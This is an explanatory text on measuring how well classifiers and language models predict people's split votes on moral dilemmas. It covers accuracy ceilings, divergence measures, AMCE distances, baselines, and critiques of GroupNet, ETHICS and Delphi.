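When the "right answers" in a test are individual people's votes, no model can get them all right, because people who read the same dilemma disagree. Suppose a share p of people say yes. The model knows nothing about the person whose vote it has to predict, and outputs "yes" with probability q. It is right with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1).

If the share of yes votes, p, is above one half, expected accuracy increases with q, the probability that the model says yes. The model then does best by always saying yes, which is right a share p of the time. If p is below one half, it does best by always saying no, which is right 1 − p of the time. The accuracy ceiling is therefore the larger vote share, averaged over all the dilemmas in the test.

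If a test has three dilemmas, and 62% of people say yes to the theft case, 75% to the second and 90% to the third, the ceiling is (62 + 75 + 90)/3, or 75.7%. A model that scores 74% looks mediocre but can improve by at most 1.7 percentage points.

A model that has learned all three vote shares exactly and samples its answers in proportion to them is right 52.9%, 62.5% and 82% of the time. It averages 65.8%, ten points less than a model that always says yes and shows no sign that anyone disagrees. A developer who picks the most accurate model will therefore tend to pick one that hides disagreement.

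The 65.8% is also how often two randomly chosen respondents agree. People sometimes treat this figure as the limit for a model, so a model that scores 75% just by learning to say yes seems to have superhuman moral insight. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, cites simulations by Richie and co-authors that also show that agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on a model's performance.

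The true vote shares are unknown, so the developer has to estimate the ceiling. Estimates based on few votes are too high on average. If the population is evenly divided, the true ceiling is 50%. But three voters can only split 3 to 0, which happens a quarter of the time, or 2 to 1, so the larger share in the sample averages 75%. Even with 100 voters, it averages 54%. Careless answers lower the estimate because they make people seem to disagree more than they do.

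These problems can change the conclusion completely. Inoshita studied a dataset of texts labelled with emotions, with about 3.4 annotators per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimated ceiling ranged from about 61% to 74% depending on the statistical method. Estimates of how many of one classifier's errors no model could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%, which is impossible. After allowing for annotator noise, Inoshita concluded only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable. Inoshita also split each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier, so that the same chance fluctuations couldn't affect both. A developer with a hundred votes per dilemma can easily do the same.

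In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used about 15.2 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. They estimated the accuracy ceiling at 80.4% by predicting the majority choice in each dilemma. This is probably too high, since each vote was counted in the majority used to predict it and many dilemmas had few votes. Their best model scored 76.8%, so it may have been less than 3.6 points below the true ceiling. On the 14 kidney cases that Dickerson and colleagues used, about 17% of human answers went against the majority, so the ceiling is about 83%.

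The ceiling applies only to models that see the dilemma and nothing else, not to those adapted to one person's earlier answers.

### Measures of match

For a developer who wants the majority answer, the obvious measure is the share of dilemmas on which the model's most probable answer is the one most people chose. A perfect score is possible on this measure because each dilemma has a single fixed majority answer. An accuracy of 75% could therefore describe either a model that predicts individual votes nearly as well as possible or one that gets the majority answer wrong on a quarter of the dilemmas, so developers should state which measure they used.

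For a developer who wants the model to reproduce the split in people's votes, the simplest measure is |p − q|, the absolute difference between the share of people who say yes (p) and the model's probability of saying yes (q). If 62% of people say yes and the model's probability is 0.9, the difference is 28 percentage points. With more than two options, such as a third button for flipping a coin, the equivalent is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all the options and ranges from 0 to 1.

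The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the people's shares P with the model's probabilities Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)],

summed over the possible answers y. It is zero when the two match and grows very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. For a fixed set of votes, it differs from the usual training loss only by a constant. If the model gives a probability of exactly zero to an answer that anyone chose, the KL divergence is infinite.

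The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both P and Q with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) notes that Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the two distributions alike and, with base-2 logarithms, stays between 0 and 1. A model that is certain of "yes" on the theft dilemma has an infinite KL divergence but a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.22.

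The developer may also want to know whether the model can tell contested dilemmas from easy ones. The entropy of a set of shares, −Σ P(y) log P(y), measures how evenly they are split. In base 2 it is 1 for an even split between two options and 0 for unanimity. The human entropies for the three dilemmas are 0.96, 0.81 and 0.47. The developer can correlate these with the entropies of the model's probabilities. The correlation is high if the model is less certain where people disagree more.

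Here is how five invented models do on the three dilemmas, with logarithms to base 2 and each difference and divergence averaged over the dilemmas:

| Model's probabilities of "yes" | Majority answers matched | Difference in vote share | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.75, 0.90 (exact) | 3 of 3 | 0 points | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 (overconfident) | 3 of 3 | 23 points | 0.88 | 0.11 | undefined |
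| 0.90, 0.75, 0.62 (wrong order) | 3 of 3 | 19 points | 0.23 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| 0.48, 0.75, 0.90 (narrow miss) | 2 of 3 | 5 points | 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| 0.38, 0.25, 0.10 (opposite) | 0 of 3 | 51 points | 1.17 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Agreement with the majority can't distinguish the first three models, and it ranks the narrow miss below the overconfident model, even though the narrow miss describes people far better. The entropy correlation is perfect for a model that gets every answer backwards, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more popular, so reporting it alone would be misleading. KL divergence can also mislead, because moving the overconfident model from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise its score to about 1.7, which is worse than the score of the model that gets every majority wrong.

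Real models can also score about the same on one measure and differently on another. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained the same language model once on majority labels and once on the full vote shares. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 annotators per item. The two versions agreed with the most common label 76.9% and 77.8% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. But training on the vote shares reduced the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.136 and raised the entropy correlation from 0.49 to 0.64.

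As a free substitute for the votes, Kohli also tried treating every majority label as uncertain by the same small amount. This closed more than half of the gap in KL divergence but didn't improve the entropy correlation. The model had become less confident on every item without learning which items people disagree about. A developer who looked only at the KL divergence might have thought most of the votes were unnecessary.

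Standard calibration tests can also mislead. They check, for example, whether answers the model gives a 62% probability are correct 62% of the time. If "correct" means matching the majority label, a model that outputs 0.62 on dilemmas like the theft case will be correct every time, and the test will count it as underconfident. In Kohli's experiment, the model trained on majority labels got the better calibration score for this reason. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) instead treats one randomly drawn annotator's answer as correct, so a model that outputs 0.62 on these dilemmas is right 62% of the time.

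When a dilemma has only a handful of votes, its vote share is too uncertain to compare with anything. The developer can instead score the model's probability q against each vote v, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, using the squared error (q − v)². Averaged over the whole population, this comes to

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is the same for every model, so the score is lowest when q equals the true share, p. On the theft dilemma it is 0.236 for a model that outputs 0.62, 0.25 for one that outputs 0.5 and 0.38 for one that gives "yes" a probability of 1. The score works even with one vote per dilemma, provided there are many dilemmas.

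None of the measures of distributional match captures how bad the model's decisions are. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) therefore penalizes a mistake more when people largely agree. If the penalty is the gap between the two vote shares, choosing the minority's answer adds 0.24 on the theft dilemma and 0.80 on the one where 90% say yes. Two models that each miss one majority answer could then get very different scores. For a developer who wants the model to follow majorities, this seems better than counting all mistakes equally, since a 51 to 49 majority may be an accident of sampling.

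No single number measures all of this, and reporting several takes little extra work. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which compares people's and models' judgements of text and images, reports agreement with the majority label, two measures of distributional match, and the correlation between human and model uncertainty. The developer should still say in advance which measures will determine whether the model has succeeded.

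### The distance between AMCEs

Studies based on the Moral Machine often compare how much each feature matters to people and to a model, instead of comparing answers to particular dilemmas. If hₖ is the human AMCE for feature k and mₖ is the model's, the distance is

D = √Σ (mₖ − hₖ)²,

summed over the nine features. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, calculated it for 75 configurations of language models and found that a tenfold increase in size goes with a distance about 21% smaller. This makes for an easy comparison, but the distance leaves out a good deal.

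The distance between a model's preferences and human preferences doesn't distinguish exaggerating a human preference from reversing it. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), the human average marginal component effect (AMCE) for sparing people over pets was about 0.6, and GPT-4's was above 0.9. For sparing fit people over less fit ones, the human AMCE was 0.2 and GPT-4's was −0.1. Both features add about the same amount to the distance, although GPT-4 exaggerated the human preference on the first and reversed it on the second.

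A distance of zero also doesn't mean the model matches people on any particular dilemma. Suppose 75% of people save the young person in every dilemma, while a model saves the young person every time in three-quarters of the dilemmas and never in the rest. Both have an AMCE of 0.50 for age. But the model goes against the majority in a quarter of the dilemmas, and its vote shares are off by 37.5 percentage points on average.

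Even the human average marginal component effect (AMCE) can contradict what most people prefer. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed this for surveys about political candidates. Imagine that 60% of people prefer to save women, but this preference decides only a tenth of their choices and the rest split evenly between men and women. The other 40% always save men. The AMCE for saving women is then 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34, although most people prefer to save women. A model could match this figure exactly and still favour men, whom only a minority prefers to save.

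The raw distance is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that chooses at random has an AMCE of zero on every feature. Its distance would be about 1.1 or 1.2, based on the rounded human values that bin Ahmad and Takemoto give. Among the 52 models in their study, released in 2023 and 2024, the median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, so about half of the open models did no better than chance.

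### Baselines

The coin is one of several simple baselines that a trained model should beat. Another is a program that gives the same answer to every dilemma. On the three dilemmas above, always answering "yes" reaches the accuracy ceiling because "yes" is the majority answer to each. The developer can prevent this by wording half of the dilemmas so that most people say no. For distributional match, the equivalent program always outputs the average share of "yes", here 0.757. Its average error is under ten points, even though it ignores what the dilemmas say.

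A harder rival is a simple model that adds up weights for a few features. Agrawal and colleagues trained several models on 80% of their Moral Machine choices and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two rules (avoid swerving, protect people crossing legally) | 63.0% |
| One weight for each kind of character | 71.9% |
| Both combined (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| Neural network (over 3,000 weights) | 76.8% |
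| Estimated ceiling | 80.4% |

The neural network's 76.8% is much less impressive beside the 75.6% from a model with only a handful of weights. If a large trained model can't beat the simple one, it has probably learned the same few regularities using more compute.

The developer also needs a human reference for the model's score. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the labels that people and models gave to speeches. The total variation distance between a group of models and the human annotators was 0.49, close to the 0.45 between two halves of the human annotators and well below the 0.75 of a randomised baseline. On the theft dilemma, even a model that predicts the population's exact share will differ from the sample because of sampling error, by about four percentage points on average with 100 votes and about twelve with ten.

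### Test sets

A model that has seen the theft dilemma in training can reproduce its vote share, so the test needs dilemmas the model hasn't seen. If the developer has five versions of the theft dilemma, they should all go in the training set or all go in the test set. Otherwise the test will mostly measure memory. The developer can make the test harder by holding out a whole topic, such as money. A model that does well on familiar dilemmas but no better than the baselines on new ones has memorised answers without learning what determines them.

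The measure of success also needs people whose votes the model hasn't seen. Kohli retrained the models on 80 of the 100 annotators and tested them against the other 20, and the conclusions held. The developer should divide respondents this way, keeping all of a person's votes in the same group. If the model matches the people in its training data much better than the others, it has learned the quirks of that sample. Respondents held back from the same survey share its biases, though, so a small new sample from the population is a better check.

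Rewording a question tests whether the model responds to the situation or to the phrasing. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) measures a model's uncertainty both within one form of a question and across several forms. Measuring both matters because a model might choose "report" with probability 0.95 when it is option A and 0.29 when it is option B. The average, 0.62, would match a population in which 62% of people choose "report", even though the model's answer depends heavily on the order of the options. Some rewordings change people's answers too, so the fairest tests either make changes that shouldn't affect anyone's answer, such as swapping the option letters, or give both versions to people as well.

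The developer should also report results separately for contested and uncontested dilemmas. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that the difference in vote share between models and people was small where nearly everyone agreed and rose to 0.3 or more where people split about evenly. The difference grows partly because a model that is always certain of the majority answer is off by 10 points on a 90% majority and by 50 on an even split. An average over mostly easy dilemmas would hide this pattern. A method can also do worse on the clear dilemmas. Kohli's heaviest use of the free substitute did slightly better than real votes on the most contested third of items, but more than twice as badly on the clearest third. If there are few votes per dilemma, the developer should use some of them to sort the dilemmas and others to score the model, because a lopsided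 result among eight people is often luck.

Results for subgroups show whose views the model gets wrong. Suppose that 80% of the population belongs to a group in which 70% say yes to the theft dilemma, and the other 20% to a group in which 30% do. The overall share is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. A model that outputs 0.62 matches the population exactly, but it is 8 points off for the larger group and 32 points off for the smaller group. These gaps aren't errors if the target is the whole population, but anyone who plans to use the model with the smaller group needs to know about them.

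Models that try to predict individuals have a similar weakness. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that they do worse on people who disagree more with other annotators, with no significant benefit from having more of a person's answers. Collecting extra answers from unusual respondents may therefore not be enough. Each subgroup also needs its own sample, since 20 people from a minority give a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

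Researchers should check the data behind large errors before blaming the model. In one Moral Machine dilemma, 99.4% of 649 recorded choices were to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, the corresponding share was only 11% to 26%. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the data for that dilemma were unreliable, and a model whose prediction disagreed with the data was probably right about people's preferences.

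### Criticism of matching human verdicts

Passing all of these tests shows only that a model can match answers to prepared questions. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the 2026 AAAI conference, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 75% compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, and 96% used a fixed set of cases. Only 41% checked whether models judged similar cases consistently, and only 15% checked whether their verdicts were reasonable even if they differed from the reference.

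Snoswell and colleagues object that most difficult moral questions have no single correct answer to compare a model's answer with, because reasonable people disagree about them. They add that combining people's judgements doesn't supply one either, citing List and Pettit's theorem on contradictory majorities. They would instead check whether a model keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, gives good reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes.

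This objection is weak against a model that only predicts what people choose, but much stronger when a developer presents 95% agreement with the majority as evidence that her model gives good moral advice. The other 5% of answers might be close calls, or they might include advice that nearly everyone would find appalling, so she should at least read them. Somebody also has to decide which answers count as "reasonable", which again raises the question of the developer's authority, though people may agree more easily on which answers are unacceptable than on which is best.

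Their other main criticism applies whatever the model is for. Nearly all the papers used short cases in which the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing "99% of the work" for the model. The theft dilemma has the same flaw, since it states in one sentence that there was a theft, that the culprit is a friend and that reporting is an option. A real user might write two pages about a bad week at the shop and mention the missing money once, in passing. To test whether the model picks out such facts itself, the developer could put some of her dilemmas in long, untidy messages. She would have to show people the same messages, since they may miss the theft too.

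## Training a classifier on the choices

The cheapest model a developer can train on group choice data is a classifier, which can predict how people will split on a new dilemma but can't write advice. Deng and colleagues trained a recent example, GroupNet, on everyday yes-or-no dilemmas, and it is small enough to follow from start to finish.

### How GroupNet works

Deng and colleagues drew 600 dilemmas at random from DailyDilemmas, a public collection, and kept 480 for training and 120 for testing. They recruited 200 people online, and each person answered 300 questions: 230 from the training dilemmas, 60 from the test dilemmas, and 10 attention checks on which nearly everyone agrees. Each training dilemma therefore received about 96 answers and each test dilemma about 100, far more than in most datasets.

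The model has two parts. BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, turns the dilemma into a list of numbers (768 in the standard version) that represents its content. A small neural network then computes one score for "yes" and one for "no" from this list. The difference between the two scores determines the probability of "yes", as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned this model on the individual choices of 120 participants with cross-entropy loss, so it was trained to predict the vote share.

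If those 120 people each answered 230 training questions, GroupNet learned from about 27,600 choices. But the choices cover only 480 different texts, which is a very small training set for predicting answers to new dilemmas. Another hundred votes on the theft dilemma would make the estimate of its vote share more precise, but they wouldn't help a model predict how people would judge a lie or a broken promise.

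### What 59.5% accuracy means

GroupNet predicted 59.5% of individual choices correctly on the group data, only 9.5 percentage points better than random guessing. This result is hard to judge because Deng and colleagues don't report the highest accuracy possible for a model that sees only the dilemma, or the accuracy of always answering "yes".

The missing ceiling matters a great deal. Suppose the majority on every dilemma has the same size m, and GroupNet's top answer matches the majority on a share g of the dilemmas. Its accuracy on individual votes is then gm + (1 − g)(1 − m). Setting this equal to 0.595 gives:

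| Size of every majority (the ceiling) | Majority answers GroupNet would have right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 98% |
| 62% | 90% |
| 70% | 74% |
| 80% | 66% |

A score of 59.5% could come from a nearly perfect model of a very divided population or a weak model of a population that mostly agrees. With about 100 votes on each test dilemma, the researchers could have estimated the highest possible score fairly well.

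Other results in the paper suggest that GroupNet probably did not learn the vote shares. If it had, its uncertainty would correlate strongly with people's, but Deng and colleagues found correlations of only 0.01 and 0.13. The dilemmas clearly varied in how much they divided people, since GroupNet was less accurate on the more divisive ones. The paper's text and figure caption differ on which models the correlations belong to. According to the text, 0.01 is for GroupNet and 0.13 is for the models of individual people, while the caption gives 0.01 as the correlation before fine-tuning and 0.13 as the correlation after it. GroupNet learned essentially nothing about which dilemmas divide people if the text is right. It may have learned a little if the caption is right, but a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

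Classifiers can learn where people disagree, at least on some tasks. Kohli's model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, reached a correlation of 0.64 after training on full vote shares. Moral dilemmas may be harder, but the small number of training texts is probably a large part of GroupNet's problem.

### A separate model for each person

Deng and colleagues next made a copy of GroupNet for each participant, which they call IndivNet, and trained it further on about 200 of that person's answers. According to the figure caption, they mixed each person's answers with group data in a ratio of four to one, which should help each copy keep what GroupNet had learned.

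| | Accuracy on group data | Accuracy on individuals' data |
|---|---|---|
| GroupNet | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| Individual models | 59.6% | 63.4% |

With about 200 of a person's earlier answers, the model therefore correctly predicted roughly three more of their choices in every hundred. (The caption gives the average gain as 2%, not the 3.2 points in the text.) The individual models did better than GroupNet on the dilemmas that divided people most, and slightly worse on the rest. This makes sense because one person's history adds little except noise when 95% of people agree on a dilemma, but it is the only information a model can use to predict their choice when people are evenly split.

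Deng and colleagues also trained models that predict each person's choices from a set of named concepts, and found two main groups of participants. One group's models put most weight on loyalty and the other's on who is responsible. The main individual models get more than a third of choices wrong, so the weights in these related models are weak evidence about why people choose as they do, including why they split 62 to 38 in the theft dilemma.

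A simpler explanation for the 3.2 points is that some people say "yes" more often than others. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, tested a similar explanation on a different task. Twenty-three trained annotators had labelled 35,108 tweets for five moral themes. For the care theme, for instance, an annotator could mark a tweet as expressing care, harm, or neither. Most tweets had three or four annotators, who often disagreed.

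Ren and colleagues compared three classifiers built on BERT. The first, an ordinary classifier, makes the same prediction for every annotator. The second adds three numbers per annotator, one for each possible label, which raise or lower the scores of those labels on every tweet. The third gives each annotator a full set of weights (771 numbers), so it can represent two people reacting differently to the same content. They measured success by macro F1, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are right with the share of cases it finds, and counts rare labels as much as common ones.

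| Classifier | Macro F1 on individual labels |
|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 62.6 |
| Three numbers per annotator | 66.8 |
| Full set of weights per annotator | 72.8 |

In the theft dilemma, a group model that predicts 62% gives "yes" a score 0.49 higher than "no". The second classifier's extra numbers might add 1 to that difference for someone who says "yes" readily, which raises the prediction to 82%, or subtract 1 for someone reluctant, which lowers it to 38%. The adjustment is the same on every dilemma, so unlike the full set of weights, it can't represent a person who is strict about theft and relaxed about lying.

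The second classifier needs only 69 extra numbers per theme, yet it achieved about 40% of the total improvement. Ren and colleagues got similar performance when they replaced the learned numbers with a count of how often each annotator used each label. Much of what looks like individual moral perspective may therefore be a habit of using one label more than another. Deng and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so their gain could also come mostly from this habit.

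Modelling individuals also did not improve predictions for the group. Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators and compared the result with the combined label for each tweet. The classifier with full weights did substantially worse than an ordinary one trained directly on combined labels, probably because it had to predict how annotators would label kinds of tweets they had never seen. The classifier with three numbers per annotator did about as well as the ordinary one. A developer who wants the majority answer should therefore start with a group model, and would also need one for new users, who have no weights because their answers aren't in the data.

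### Picking dilemmas that divide people

Deng and colleagues then used the individual models to choose questions. They found dilemmas on which two participants' models predicted opposite answers, and gave those dilemmas to both participants. For comparison, they also used dilemmas chosen by a zero-shot model, which hadn't learned from the participants' answers.

| | Zero-shot model | Individual models |
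|---|---|---|
| The two people disagreed | 37% of trials | 43% of trials |
| They disagreed in the predicted direction | 48% of disagreements | 77% of disagreements |

Multiplying the two rows shows that both people answered as predicted, on opposite sides, in about 33% of trials with the individual models and 18% with the zero-shot model.

Two people picked at random would disagree about the theft dilemma 47% of the time, so the 43% is less impressive than it looks. Someone who wanted to divide people could do at least as well by choosing dilemmas with close votes, without modelling anybody.

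The 77% is more interesting, because a model with no information about the two people should get the direction right only half the time. But here, too, how often each person says "yes" could explain much of the accuracy. Suppose Ana says "yes" to 70% of all dilemmas and Ben to 40%, whatever the dilemma is about. Ana says "yes" and Ben "no" 42% of the time, and the reverse happens 12% of the time. When they disagree, always predicting "yes" for Ana and "no" for Ben is then right 78% of the time. The experiment can't rule out this explanation because the zero-shot model had no information about either person. A fairer baseline would have included how often each of them says "yes".

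Deng and colleagues describe the result as manipulation of human choices. That seems too strong, because the models only selected questions. The experiment doesn't show that anyone answered a dilemma differently than they otherwise would have.

Selecting questions can still do harm. The organiser of a staff meeting or a public consultation could fill the agenda with topics that set two factions against each other, or leave those topics out so that everybody seems to agree. A political campaign could look for an issue that divides two groups of voters who normally vote together. The method needs only a small, cheap model and a couple of hundred answers per person, and many online platforms hold far more data than that on their users. Deng and colleagues call for ethical guidelines to prevent such misuse. The small effects suggest that the misuse wouldn't work very well yet, but a developer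 can easily take some precautions, such as treating each person's answers as sensitive data, deleting individual models she doesn't need, and publishing how she chose her dilemmas.

There is also a legitimate use. A dilemma that divides people reveals more about their differences than one on which they all agree, and Deng and colleagues suggest generating such dilemmas to study how people's values vary.

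### ETHICS: removing the contested cases

Researchers mostly trained earlier classifiers on cases where people agreed. When Hendrycks and colleagues built the ETHICS dataset in 2020, they kept a short everyday scenario only if at least four of five raters agreed. For longer stories from a Reddit forum, they required 95% of voters to agree.

This makes the test much easier to score, since each remaining case has a clear answer. On the everyday scenarios, the standard version of BERT got about 87% right after training, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model of the same kind, got about 90%. On a harder set, filtered to remove cases that models can solve from superficial cues, the scores dropped to about 49% and 63%. GroupNet uses the same type of encoder as BERT but got 59.5%. Much of the gap between that and BERT's 87% must come from the tests, because a classifier can't get 87% of individual votes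 right on dilemmas that split people 62 to 38. ETHICS also had thousands of training examples rather than 480.

Five raters are too few to remove contested cases reliably. If 62% of a population would say "yes", at least four of five randomly chosen raters will agree about 44% of the time. In roughly one in six of those cases, they will agree on "no". A model trained on data like these learns to treat some contested dilemmas as settled, and for a few of them it learns the minority's answer. The 95% rule for the Reddit stories is much safer when a story has many votes.

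Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about a thousand contentious cases to test whether the classifiers were less certain about them. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model is less certain about a randomly chosen contentious case than about a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 50%, and the models scored between 56% and 69%. These low scores aren't surprising, since the models were trained only on clear cases, but they mean that a developer couldn't rely on such a model's confidence to identify cases where people disagree.

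*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to *ETHICS* with nearly 78,000 examples, also leaves out examples with split evaluations. Excluding them is reasonable for testing whether a model's judgments match widely shared norms, but a developer then learns nothing about the questions on which choosing by majority is controversial.

### Delphi

Delphi, the model of everyday moral judgement that Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, was far larger. They started with a version of T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, that already had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it for about 72 hours on Google's specialised chips, using the Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgements. Given a description such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend", Delphi outputs a class (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase, such as "it's rude".

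The 1.7 million items are training examples, not votes. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a collection of short rules about everyday behaviour, which Jiang and colleagues turned into questions and answers using templates. For instance, from the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", a program also made the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". Each example pairs a text with one judgement instead of a vote share. The people who supplied the judgements were mainly educated white Americans working on crowdsourcing sites.

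Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8% is the share of its answers to 1,000 new examples that a majority of three crowd workers judged plausible. On a contested dilemma, people may find both "yes" and "no" plausible, so a model can score well on this test without being able to predict which answer is more popular.

The comparison with general-purpose models is now mainly of historical interest, because today's models are much stronger than those tested. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, scored 60.2% when given only the question and 82.8% when the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. In the 2025 journal version, GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. It could probably have scored higher with them, since they improved GPT-3's score by more than 20 points. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank, or about 1,700 examples. It probably gained most of its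 ability from its earlier training and learned from the Norm Bank how to apply that knowledge to short moral questions.

#### Errors

The public sent more than four million queries to Delphi's website and soon found strange answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi classified spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers. The site added a disclaimer within days, and then a form with three boxes that visitors had to tick before asking a question.

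Jiang and colleagues then tested Delphi more systematically by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights, so they counted each disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When the researchers wrote "should have the right" instead, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have come from Delphi treating the statements as descriptions of the world, where poor people often can't exercise their rights.

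An improved version, Delphi+, made fewer of these errors after training on new judgements of 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about gender or race. Its error rate was 0.7% with the original wording, down from 1.3%. Adding data on topics where a model does badly is a practical remedy, but only once somebody has noticed the problem.

### The dispute over Delphi

The objection that Delphi can't avoid prescribing came mainly from Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argue that if Jiang and colleagues wanted to describe what people think, they should have compared Delphi with surveys and experiments, the usual tools for this.

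Talat and colleagues have other objections too:

- The data mix morality with other things. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is advice about health. For drinking coffee as a Mormon, it is "you shouldn't", which reflects a religious rule.
- Short descriptions leave out context that people rely on. They can also be ambiguous. "Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" could describe either the weapon or the victim's lunch.
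- Societies work out their ethics through argument and dissent, and an average of current opinions can't replace that process.
- Nobody can hold a model responsible for its judgements, so relying on them is dangerous "at any accuracy".

Besides the comparison with the World Values Survey, Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgements about particular cases. Delphi does roughly this by machine. They add that learning from examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing down principles would, though they accept it can't remove them altogether. The journal version states that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on people's everyday moral decisions.

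The journal version also describes Delphi-Hybrid, a system that takes a step towards reflective equilibrium, Rawls's later method. It breaks a description such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts, gets Delphi's judgement on each part and on several paraphrases, and adds judgements from ten general rules, including "do not kill". A program then looks for the verdict that fits these judgements with the least contradiction. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally extreme queries designed to make Delphi fail, but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary ones. The system also lets a person see which judgements led to the verdict.

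Talat and colleagues make the stronger argument about what Delphi's outputs mean, because Jiang and colleagues themselves used Delphi to decide which sentences a story-writing model should produce, and that use is hard to call description. A classifier trained on votes avoids much of the problem if it reports a percentage and names the population that voted instead of giving a verdict.

Their claim that such models are unsafe at any accuracy goes too far. A chatbot without a moral classifier still gives moral advice, based on whatever it happened to learn in training, and nobody can hold the chatbot responsible either. The company that deploys the system can be responsible in both cases. A separate classifier may make it easier to hold the company responsible, because outsiders can test the classifier on thousands of cases and see what it rejects.

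### When a small classifier is enough

A small classifier suits a developer who wants to predict how one population will vote on dilemmas similar to those in her data, with a fixed set of answers. For example, a firm might have 10,000 draft questions for a staff ethics course and want to know which ones will divide its employees. A model the size of BERT can process them quickly on an ordinary computer, so the firm doesn't have to send confidential cases to another company. The model also gives the same output for a given text until somebody retrains it, which makes errors easier to track down.

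If the dilemmas are lists of features, the classifier may not need a text encoder. On the Moral Machine choices, a model with 22 weights did almost as well as a neural network. Dickerson and colleagues tried a decision tree and a small neural network on choices about who should receive a kidney.

GroupNet seems to have had too few texts, which is another reason to collect a few votes on each of many training dilemmas if the dilemmas are written in ordinary prose. If she wants to predict individuals, she should also compare the classifier with a baseline based on how often each person says "yes".

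A small classifier is a poor choice when users describe their situations in long, untidy stories. The standard BERT can process only about 400 words at a time, and it can't suggest a third option or ask for missing details, such as what stolen money was for. Those tasks require a generative language model, but the classifier can still help choose among that model's answers.

### Scoring and filtering a language model's answers

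The language model first drafts several replies. The classifier estimates how many people would approve of each one, and a simple program either picks the reply with the highest estimate or throws out those below a threshold. The language model's weights stay the same.

Jiang and colleagues tried the first method with stories. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write five-sentence stories. GPT-2 generated several sentences, and Delphi selected the one it rated most positively. On 100 stories, human readers rated the results 12% to 31% higher for kindness, fairness and similar qualities than the best alternatives, with no loss in writing quality. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer characters in text games away from harmful actions. Hendrycks and colleagues had already suggested that models trained on ETHICS could help steer chatbot outputs.

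The choice between picking and filtering matters for people with minority views. If the worker in the theft dilemma asks for advice and the program always picks the reply with the highest score, the answer will be "report your friend" every time. A filter that rejects only replies with less than 10% support would leave both answers available, and the chatbot could explain the case for each. Filtering is also easier for the classifier, which only has to recognise answers that nearly everyone rejects. The results from ETHICS and GroupNet suggest that classifiers do best when people largely agree and are much worse at recognising a close call, so a developer shouldn't yet trust a small classifier to decide when the chatbot should present both sides.

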